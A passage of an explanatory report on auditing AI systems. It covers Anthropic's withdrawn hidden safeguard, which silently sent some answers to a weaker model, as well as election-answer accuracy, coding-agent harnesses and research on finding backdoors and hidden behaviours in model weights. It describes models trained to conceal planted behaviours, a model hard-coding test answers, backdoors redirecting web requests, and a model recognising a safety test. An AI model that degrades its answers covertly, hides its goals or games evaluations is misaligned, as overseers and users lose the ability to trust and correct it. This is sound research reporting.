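Researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". Critics also worried that academics testing how well Fable writes software for training models might have been measuring the safeguard without knowing it. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

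Anthropic restricted these requests because Fable might help other developers build systems as dangerous as Fable without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but they deter only people who are willing to follow them.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement explaining why Anthropic hid the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Anthropic believed it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, release the model sooner and catch very few harmless requests.

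The concern about probing is fair, because an attacker who sees a block knows to reword the request and try again. But honest users need the same signal to know whether they are getting the model they asked for, and auditors need it to know what they are testing. Anthropic had at least disclosed the practice in general, but it was withholding whether a particular answer was affected.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, raises a broader problem. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published constitution, under which it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. The invisible safeguard worked against that aim after training had finished. An operator could use similar methods to make an honest model less honest about a sensitive subject, or to make an impartial one favour a government. It could limit the change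 to one political party's supporters, or to a single person, and quickly reverse it. These cases are hypothetical, and the article offers no evidence that any company has done this, but the Fable plan makes them harder to dismiss as technically far-fetched.

Forethought recommends that AI companies promise not to use hidden interventions of this kind, and that they publish "system specs" describing the behaviour of the whole service as well as the model. It accepts that such promises give fairly weak protection until third parties can verify them. But they would give employees a clear standard to point to if they saw a company breaking a promise.

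Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, and had rewritten the card by 11 June. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when flagged requests about AI development went to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether.

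By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version should catch more harmless requests than the hidden one, but the announcement did not estimate how many. Fable's other visible classifiers can catch even basic questions. The Understanding AI article reports that on the day after the release, the service downgraded the question "What is protein?" to Opus. By the time the article appeared, Fable was answering the question normally.

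On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both products after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

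Anthropic does this partly on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. The announcement describes a new classifier and mentions no change to the weights, but a programmer who asked the same debugging question in June and again in July could have received an answer from Fable the first time and from Opus the second. The card's Fable scores all predate the new classifier.

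### Voting questions and the developer interface

Anthropic's card also reports tests of Fable on election-related requests. On claude.ai, Fable responded harmlessly to all 300 prompts that broke Anthropic's rules and refused none of 300 legitimate ones. Through the API, it responded harmlessly to 99.33% of the rule-breaking prompts and again refused no legitimate ones. These scores measure whether Fable refuses appropriately, not whether its answers are accurate, such as the date it gives for registering to vote.

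An outside study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, examined the accuracy of AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026) describes it for the nonprofit in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The research firm Dewey collected 151,872 answers from seven products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The answers averaged about ten citations each, so retrieval was evidently part of what the study measured.

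McQue (2026) covered the results for the broadcaster NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the story's main figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

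Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since the self-harm results show how much Claude's behaviour can differ between the two routes. But it matters which safeguard was missing. Fable's classifiers for hacking and biology would not correct a wrong registration deadline, whereas the app's system prompt or its way of searching the web might. The nonprofit's check compared the finished answers, so it could have detected an effect from either. How much weight the check deserves depends on its sample size, which Bot Mutiny's summary does not give. The researchers would have needed about 300 questions through each route to be reasonably sure of detecting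 a fall in the error rate from 33% to 23%.

The API results would have mattered to other companies' customers even if the app had done better, because a developer who builds a voting assistant on Claude gets the API's behaviour, plus any instructions and search tools they add.

The same dispute arose in 2024, when researchers put voters' questions to several models and their experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. The researchers explained in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces, which do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Meta responded that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not something the public would use to ask about elections. That description was fair, but developers could still put the model into products that voters used.

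NPR also ran a small test of five chatbots, using invented voters in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, including a claim that the voter was in a hurry, Claude and three others listed candidates who matched the voter's views. Anthropic said Claude had only been responding to the criteria in the prompts, and that the company had recently updated the default instructions on claude.ai to improve answers to such requests. Such updates do not apply to the API, so an earlier finding that claude.ai and the API gave comparable answers may no longer hold for voting advice.

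## Coding agents: prompts built on the user's computer, weights kept on the server

DeepSeek lets outsiders download its models' weights but not its app's prompts and filters. Many coding agents, in which a model reads and edits a programmer's files, do the opposite. The harness runs on the programmer's computer, where anyone can examine it, and sends each request to a model whose weights stay on a company's servers.

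OpenAI publishes the code of its agent Codex CLI, and Google has published the code of Gemini CLI. Anyone who reads this code can learn most of π, the rule for which context the model gets, but can learn about p(y | c), the probability of output y given context c, only by sending requests.

### One bug fix in two turns

Suppose Ben, who maintains the kettle shop's website, opens Codex in the folder that holds the site's code and types, "The return deadline is a day too early. Fix it." An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains what the model then receives:

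| Part of the context | Where it comes from | Does it pass through Ben's computer? |
|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server | No |
| Tool descriptions | Codex, OpenAI's API and any tool servers Ben has connected | Yes |
| Instructions for the chosen model | OpenAI, unless Ben supplies his own file | Yes |
| Rules on which folders Codex may change and when it must ask permission | Templates in Codex | Yes |
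| Standing instructions | Files such as AGENTS.md, which Ben's team keeps with the code | Yes |
| Current folder and command shell | Ben's computer | Yes |
| The request | Ben | Yes |

None of this includes the shop's code, so the model's first output is a tool call to print returns.py. Codex runs the command, adds the call and the file's text to the end of the context, and sends everything again. The second output is an edit that changes 29 days to 30, and the third is a command to run the tests. After the tests pass, the model writes that it has corrected the return period. This output contains no tool call, so the loop stops. Bolin calls everything from Ben's message to this reply one turn, which here took four requests.

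Ben then tells Codex that the deadline is still wrong for orders placed just after midnight. Codex sends the whole first turn again, including the old text of returns.py, with the new message at the end. The model requests the file that records order times. The server's clock turns out to be two hours behind the shop's, so it still shows the previous day when these orders are placed. The second turn ends after another edit and another test.

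Codex resends the history because it does not use the API's option to continue from a stored response. Each request is therefore nearly self-contained, as Fielding recommended. Ben can also change the address Codex sends its requests to, so he could pass them through a small program that records them.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. One of them, Gemini CLI, merges instruction files named GEMINI.md from the user's home folder, the project and any extensions. The model can use its ordinary editing tools to write lasting notes into these files or into a private memory file for the project, so a note it saves can change what it reads days later. The client also contains the code that chooses a Gemini model for each request, a step that chatbots usually run on the server, where users can't see it.

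The code also shows which limits hold whatever the model writes. Codex makes the folder that stores a project's history read-only, even when the agent may change everything around it. This protection covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools that Ben connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. In OpenCode, another open-source harness, the editing tool's description includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. An auditor who had only the prompt could mistake the warning for an enforced limit.

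### Claude Code's leaked source and Apple's prompt files

Anthropic does not publish the source of Claude Code, but in March 2026 it released a readable copy by mistake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Programmers install Claude Code from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Companies usually scramble such code before releasing it, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the researcher Chaofan Shou found the map and published more than 512,000 lines of code, and people had copied it over 40,000 times before Anthropic took the package down. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, "human error in release packaging, not a security breach".

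Readers of the leaked code found unreleased features called Kairos and autoDream. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, by a daily user of the program, also lists fake tools, an "undercover mode" and text patterns for detecting a frustrated user. These patterns are part of the harness, so an auditor would not find them in the weights.

The leak also showed that Anthropic's staff and customers got different prompts. Barbaste and colleagues found that the staff version limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its closing summary, as an experiment. Customers' versions had only a general instruction to be brief. A rule against reporting failed tests as passed also went to staff first. Employees who tried Claude Code before a release were therefore testing a somewhat different product.

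The leaked code went out of date quickly. By July Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206, and it has since cut most of the prompt for newer models.

Apple had a smaller exposure in August 2024, when a Reddit user found prompts for its AI features in a folder of the macOS 15.1 test version. *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts* lists prompts for suggested replies in Mail and the Memories feature in Photos, among others. One prompt included the line "Do not hallucinate", and Heise's *AI*, a news report on the files, mentions experts who doubted that a model could reliably obey it.

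The files also did not show conclusively how the features worked. In *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, Willison (2024) first took them as evidence that Apple was using prompts instead of adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. He then added a correction because a developer can train an adapter to work with a particular prompt, so Apple could have been using both.

### The same model in different harnesses

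Reading a harness does not show how much it affects the results. To measure that, researchers keep the model fixed and change the harness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four harnesses and gave every combination the same tasks, tool permissions and budgets. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of running the loop. One of the tests was a set of 45 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. Each combination attempted every task four times, making 180 runs, with these average scores in percent:

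| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax M3 solved twice as many tasks with OpenCode as with Codex CLI. The harness also determined which model scored higher, as DeepSeek's model beat MiniMax's in Codex CLI but lost by 30 points in OpenCode. Forty-five tasks are a small sample, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work in a computer's command line, MiniMax M3 scored between 21.6% and 39.6% depending on the harness, again doing best with OpenCode. DeepSeek's model did best with DeepAgents, the harness with which MiniMax M3 did worst.

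A harness can also run without crashes or time-outs while the agent achieves little, so an operator who monitors only those failures could choose the worse harness. On a set of office tasks lasting several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 finished every run normally in Codex CLI and scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it finished only 88% of its runs normally but scored 70.

Another experiment found much smaller differences. For Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, three models attempted 642 programming tasks in each of three harnesses, with one counted attempt per task:

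| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. Both studies used Pi and OpenCode, and the gaps in the first study shrink to 3 to 11 points when only those two are compared. The first study's lowest scores for MiniMax and Kimi came from DeepAgents and Codex CLI, which the second study did not include. OpenAI built Codex CLI for its own models, so it may work less well with other companies' models. The tasks matter too, because a model that solves 97% of them has little room to do better in another harness.

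The reported differences for Claude Opus 4.5, whose weights are not public, fall between these extremes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for the model in two harnesses, and *Position* (2026) cites users' reports of gaps of 4 to 10 points on SWE-bench Verified.

In their own experiment, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each (300 runs). For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, which could be chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per solved task as the Goose harness.

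That ratio is probably too high. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reported 28,142 tokens per solved task, with 24 of the 50 tasks solved and about 18 steps per run. This works out as

28,142 × 24 ÷ 50 ÷ 18 ≈ 750 tokens per step

A harness normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history at every step, which should take thousands of tokens. OpenCode's figure comes to about 26,000 per step. Goose's counter may therefore leave out most of the repeated text. The researchers mention differences in counting as one possible reason for the gap but still call the ratio robust. Dan and colleagues found a more believable twofold difference for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

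Public leaderboards cover many more combinations. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 143 entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, with 62,682 attempts in all. The analysis assumes that an agent's chance of solving a task follows

log-odds of success = model + harness + pairing − difficulty of the task

where "pairing" covers anything particular to one combination of model and harness. Across the leaderboard, the model term had a variance of 2.40, the harness term 0.22 and the pairing term 0.10, or 88%, 8% and 4% of the total.

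Even an 8% share has a noticeable effect. If an average agent solves a task half the time, using a model one standard deviation better than average (√2.40, or about 1.55) raises the chance of success to 82%. Using a harness one standard deviation better than average (√0.22, or about 0.47) raises it to 62%. The shares also depend on which agents are compared. On a leaderboard that includes both weak and strong models, most of the variation will come from the models, whereas a company choosing among three good models faces a narrower range.

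On SWE-bench Verified, the harness's share was 38% across all 166 entries. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the analysis could hardly separate the harness's effect from the model's. Among the 35 entries where models and harnesses overlapped, the share was 14%. None of these figures cleanly measures cause and effect, because teams choose which harness to enter with which model. As Bulut advises, anyone deploying a model should still test it in the harness they will use.

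### Do better models need less of a harness?

There is some evidence that the harness matters less to stronger models. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, changing the harness made little difference to the two stronger models' scores but shifted the weakest model's by up to 7.5 points. The pattern also held on the 51 hardest tasks, where the stronger models had more room to vary. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them depending on the harness, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32.

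The earlier table shows the opposite pattern. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 had the highest best scores and also the widest spreads, 32 and 38 points. Qwen's spread was 12 points, partly because a model that solves few tasks in any harness has less room to drop in a bad one. Better models may therefore tolerate more kinds of harness only once the tasks are easy for them.

Anthropic reported one result of each kind when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Earlier Claude models had struggled to play the game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that supplied extra tools. Fable completed it with a minimal harness that showed it screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, a harness that let the model keep notes in files improved Fable's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Anthropic gives the comparison only as a ratio, so the size of either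 gain is unclear. The two results are compatible because a better model can do without a tool that makes up for weak image recognition, and may get more out of one that stores its own conclusions.

Harness prompts are also getting shorter in places. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.2 barred Codex from fixing unrelated bugs and from saving changes to the project's history without permission, while the instructions for the GPT-5.6 models contained neither rule. The researchers think newer models have learned such norms in training. If so, an auditor who reads the client will now learn less about the agent's conduct, because more of it depends on the weights.

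### What the client's code leaves out

In January 2026, OpenAI kept Codex's instructions for each model in the public repository and shipped them with the program. The old prompt files were still in the repository in July, but Codex no longer used them. It now takes its instructions from a catalogue that it refreshes from a remote address, with a built-in copy as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change the prompt without releasing a new version, and someone who opened the most obvious files would read an outdated prompt. Mistral tests different versions of its agent's prompt on different users. In both cases the prompt still reaches the user's computer, so a recording of the requests would show it.

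A recording would not show what happens after a request arrives. OpenAI's server adds its own system message, and Anthropic's classifiers can reroute a request without any rule in the client. Ben also cannot read some of the context that passes through his computer. Codex receives the model's reasoning in encrypted form, with a readable summary, and sends the encrypted version back with the next request. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's server replaces the history with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item.

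Other parts do not exist until the agent runs. Codex's code shows that it will read AGENTS.md, but not what Ben's colleagues have written there. A connected tool server can change its list of tools during a conversation, and a web page can contain anything when the agent opens it. Bolin mentions the changing tool lists only because they make requests slower and more expensive, but they also require an auditor to save the tool descriptions from each run.

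The model is the largest omission from the client's code. None of the eleven harnesses' prompts specifies which harmful requests the model should refuse, so whether an agent will help write malware depends on the weights and on any filters at the server. An auditor can test this by sending requests. These tests are more informative than questions typed into a chatbot, because an auditor who controls the client can remove one instruction or tool at a time and repeat the request. Only xAI could do this with Grok in July 2025. However, the request identifies the model only by name, and the auditor can't confirm from the client's code which weights produced the answer.

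Auditors may also lose some of this access. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumers in June 2026, and its successor, Antigravity CLI, has no published source code.

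## Experiments that look for hidden behaviour in the weights

Auditors who download a model, or receive it from its developer, can run it in any context and watch the computation. Several experiments have measured how well this reveals behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and tried to hide.

### The case for white-box access

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one typical request in 100,000. An auditor who sends 10,000 such requests has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.99999^10,000), and needs to send about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Backdoors are even harder to find. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained a model to show when the context contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. Google's small model Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 18 quadrillion three-token triggers.

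Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that white-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. One uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. An auditor can follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. Gradients are harder to use with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a small amount, but researchers have found ways round this. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from running a gradient search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one.

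An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose a failure even if nobody has found the text that causes it. Further training on a few examples can bring out abilities that a developer tried to suppress, which matters for any model that others will be able to retrain.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might tell users what they want to hear about politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of this. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do so, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. (A failed classifier is not proof, because a better one might succeed.)

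Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes code, documentation, training data and details of deployment. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that developers let auditors work through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

Their paper surveys what each kind of access makes possible. How often auditors succeed with it is a separate question, which later experiments address.

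### AuditBench's 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others depend on the context. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

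The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, under questioning, the document-trained models admitted to the behaviour at a rate of about 51% and the conversation-trained models at about 9%. A second round of training, in a lighter or a stricter form, taught the models not to confess, and the stricter form cut both rates to 2% or less. Combining the two planting methods with the two forms of the second round produced four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

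An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model. It could write system prompts for the model and chat with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations, which were chat alone and chat with one of 12 extra tools.

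Three of the tools let the agent draw text from the model in other ways: by writing the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), by having the model write a user's message, or by giving it plain text to continue without the usual chat formatting. Each also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results. A seventh tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program.

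The remaining five were white-box tools:

- two kinds of steering vector, one meant to make the model more honest and one derived from confessions
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label
- the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer already favours
- activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
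|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or plain text, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Plain text, assisted | 58.0% |
| User messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The other four white-box tools did worse overall than the three assisted ones. On the document-trained models with the lighter second round, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter second round, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest models, which had conversation training and the stricter second round, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points.

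Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because the tools do not read activations. However, the tools require control over the exact text the model receives, including the start of its own answer. Anyone who runs downloaded weights has that control, but the user of a chatbot app does not, so these results do not mean that querying a chatbot is as good as having its weights.

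The agent also had help that a real auditor might lack. The researchers supplied a system prompt identifying the model as PRISM-4, and the training documents described how PRISM-4 behaves. Someone who received only the weights file might not know which prompt triggers a behaviour. Since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses, the success rates don't measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

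### Why useful tools often did not help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the unassisted plain-text tool, the agent never called it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions did better largely because the helper model supplied the variety that the agent's own attempts lacked.

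Other tools distracted the agent. Under honesty steering, models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false leads. When the agent had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of the runs where it read them, it used those questions to follow up theories from Petri. It found one behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37, down from 60.

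The agent could also have the right clue without recognising what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In the best cases, a tool gave the agent something specific to ask about. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders, which showed features about governance and regulation, raised this to 8 runs, and activation oracles raised it to 14. With two of the assisted tools, the agent found the bias in 15 runs. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write messages as a user, some of the invented users said they worked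 at Anthropic. The agent then posed as employees of different companies when asking questions, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the researchers chose it, and they expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. They also warn that training a single behaviour into a model leaves traces, which may make that behaviour easier to find than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training.

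Comparing a model with its original can make those traces easier to see. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest component of the change in each table of weights. The method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on AuditBench's document-trained models, but only 18% to 38% of the time on the conversation-trained ones. An auditor who didn't know how a hidden behaviour had been trained into a model could not tell which rate to expect.

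### Finding a backdoor from a one-page summary

Fatih Bulut has studied a common case in which the auditor has the original model. A company pays a supplier to fine-tune a model it trusts, and wants to know whether the new version does anything the company did not ask for. In a pilot, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M and a place to run its own analysis code. Given one backdoored and one clean version side by side, the language model identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it assessed one version alone, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones. It often detected the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without finding the trigger.

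*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) replaced this open-ended search with a one-page summary in its full experiment. A fixed script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, without running text through either model, and listed in 80 rows the words that the change affected most. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" if the prompt contained a certain project name. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the weight change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did the same.

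GPT-6 Astra read each page, along with six sample tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was for:

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged from the weight summary |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, all layers trained | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoor that sends requests to a destination not used in designing the summary | 14 of 16 |
| Backdoor that sends requests to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
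| Backdoor that adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, planted with an adapter | 0 of 48 |

Astra described the change correctly in all 40 cases in the first row. Astra flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead. It flagged only one when the brief said the company wanted the new address. Its verdicts therefore depended on the evidence and on what the brief said the company wanted.

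When backdoors are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% can mean that most flags are wrong. If a company reviewed 1,000 fine-tuned models and ten had the main backdoor, it could expect about 8.5 correct flags and 22 false ones. Fewer than three in ten of the flagged models would be backdoored.

It is unclear how much the language model contributed. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though with 26 false alarms instead of 7, and Bulut could not show that Astra was better overall. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. In this second test, the original and fine-tuned models each read six ordinary tasks with correct answers, and a program listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. From that list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 with adapters. (The difference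 between 46 and 40 could be chance.)

None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had apparently still raised the probability the models gave to "invalid". The models almost always wrote the right address anyway, so an auditor who saw only the written answers would probably have missed the change.

The summary failed on the adapters because half of it describes a part of the last layer that they left unchanged, so that half was empty. A different summary might find them. Bulut designed the page with the main backdoor in mind and did not test an attacker who knew the method. In a small trial on a model with a billion parameters, the method flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones.

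Declaring a larger model clean is harder. Bulut cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which two language models could inspect and run models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 backdoored versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 public models that the researchers had not altered, Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

### Searching for the trigger

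Flagging a model as suspicious is easier than finding what triggers its backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag tampered models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that crude backdoors often damage a model in noticeable ways, for instance by making it easier to jailbreak. But finding the trigger was hard even in simple test models, and knowing which activation direction corresponded to the attacker's goal, such as making the model stop refusing, did not help.

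Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives two reasons for more optimism. When Microsoft prompted backdoored models with the special markers from their chat format, the models repeated pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Partial or misspelt triggers also often worked, so a searcher may not need the exact phrase. That makes the 18 quadrillion possibilities easier to search, though the finding does not show how much easier.

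Another approach is to wait for the trigger to appear in use. *Watch the Weights* describes a monitor that takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and checks during each request whether the model's activations point along them. The monitor stopped up to 100% of attacks that used backdoors to switch off a model's safety training, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless requests. However, it protects users only if the operator runs it.

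### Small networks that queries could audit

*Computation, not weight access*, the study of clinical prediction networks, compared the two kinds of access directly. The networks had up to 38,401 weights and used at most 20 facts about a patient to predict the risk of death. The researchers had planted a relationship in some networks that a doctor would not expect, such as a risk that rose once a certain laboratory value passed 6 on a scale of 0 to 10.

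GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs in which it had a calculator, and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. It did just as well in the 18 of these 60 runs where it could only ask the network for predictions. Astra also found that the network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65 in six of six runs, three of them without the weights. It did worse when it had the weights but no calculator. It could read a network of 353 weights reliably, but at 3,457 weights it found one kind of planted relationship in only one of three runs.

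Queries work here because the planted effects cover a large share of the possible inputs. The simulated laboratory values were spread evenly from 0 to 10, so about 40% of patients were above the threshold of 6, and even the underestimated group was 4% of patients. Anyone who varies one input at a time will soon find the effect. A backdoor in a language model may affect almost none of the contexts that an auditor would think to try, so these results are little evidence that queries would find one.

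### Two mathematical results

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical test. Their first result shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, the codes that computers use to check who sent a message. The result strengthens the case for white-box access because it rules out finding such a backdoor by querying the model, but not by examining the model itself.

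The second result also rules out some white-box inspection, because for certain simple networks, an inspector with all the weights cannot feasibly tell a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. In these networks, one layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Training changes most of a language model's weights, so the proof does not cover language models. If its assumptions hold, though, no inspection method can work on every kind of network. The proof does not show that the backdoors people plant in practice are hard to find, and Bulut's reviewer found most of one kind.

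*Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, by Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues (2024), describes a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute anything a computer program can, given a suitable prompt. (This is not the Qiu who studied DeepSeek's API.) It resembles the software that runs PHP scripts on a web server, which someone could understand completely without knowing what any particular website will show. The weights of such a transformer would put no limits on its refusal rate or any other behaviour.

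However, Qiu and colleagues chose this transformer's weights by hand. Their proof also assumes that it can write as many intermediate steps as it needs and store numbers more precisely as the computation gets longer. Real models have a limited context and fixed precision, and training gives them tendencies that a prompt may not override. The proof does not show that training ever produces a transformer of this kind, or that some prompt can make a given chatbot do whatever the user wants.

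### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because something in the context suggests it is being tested. As with a cloaking script that runs in the browser, the auditor then has the file that contains the rule, but model weights are much harder to search than a script.

Anthropic gives an example in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a simulated pharmacy, a machine was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. Mythos 5's reasoning called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour for it would be. Since models often do not write such thoughts down, Anthropic measured test recognition in three other ways:

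- Probes compared the model's activations with directions associated with being tested or watched.
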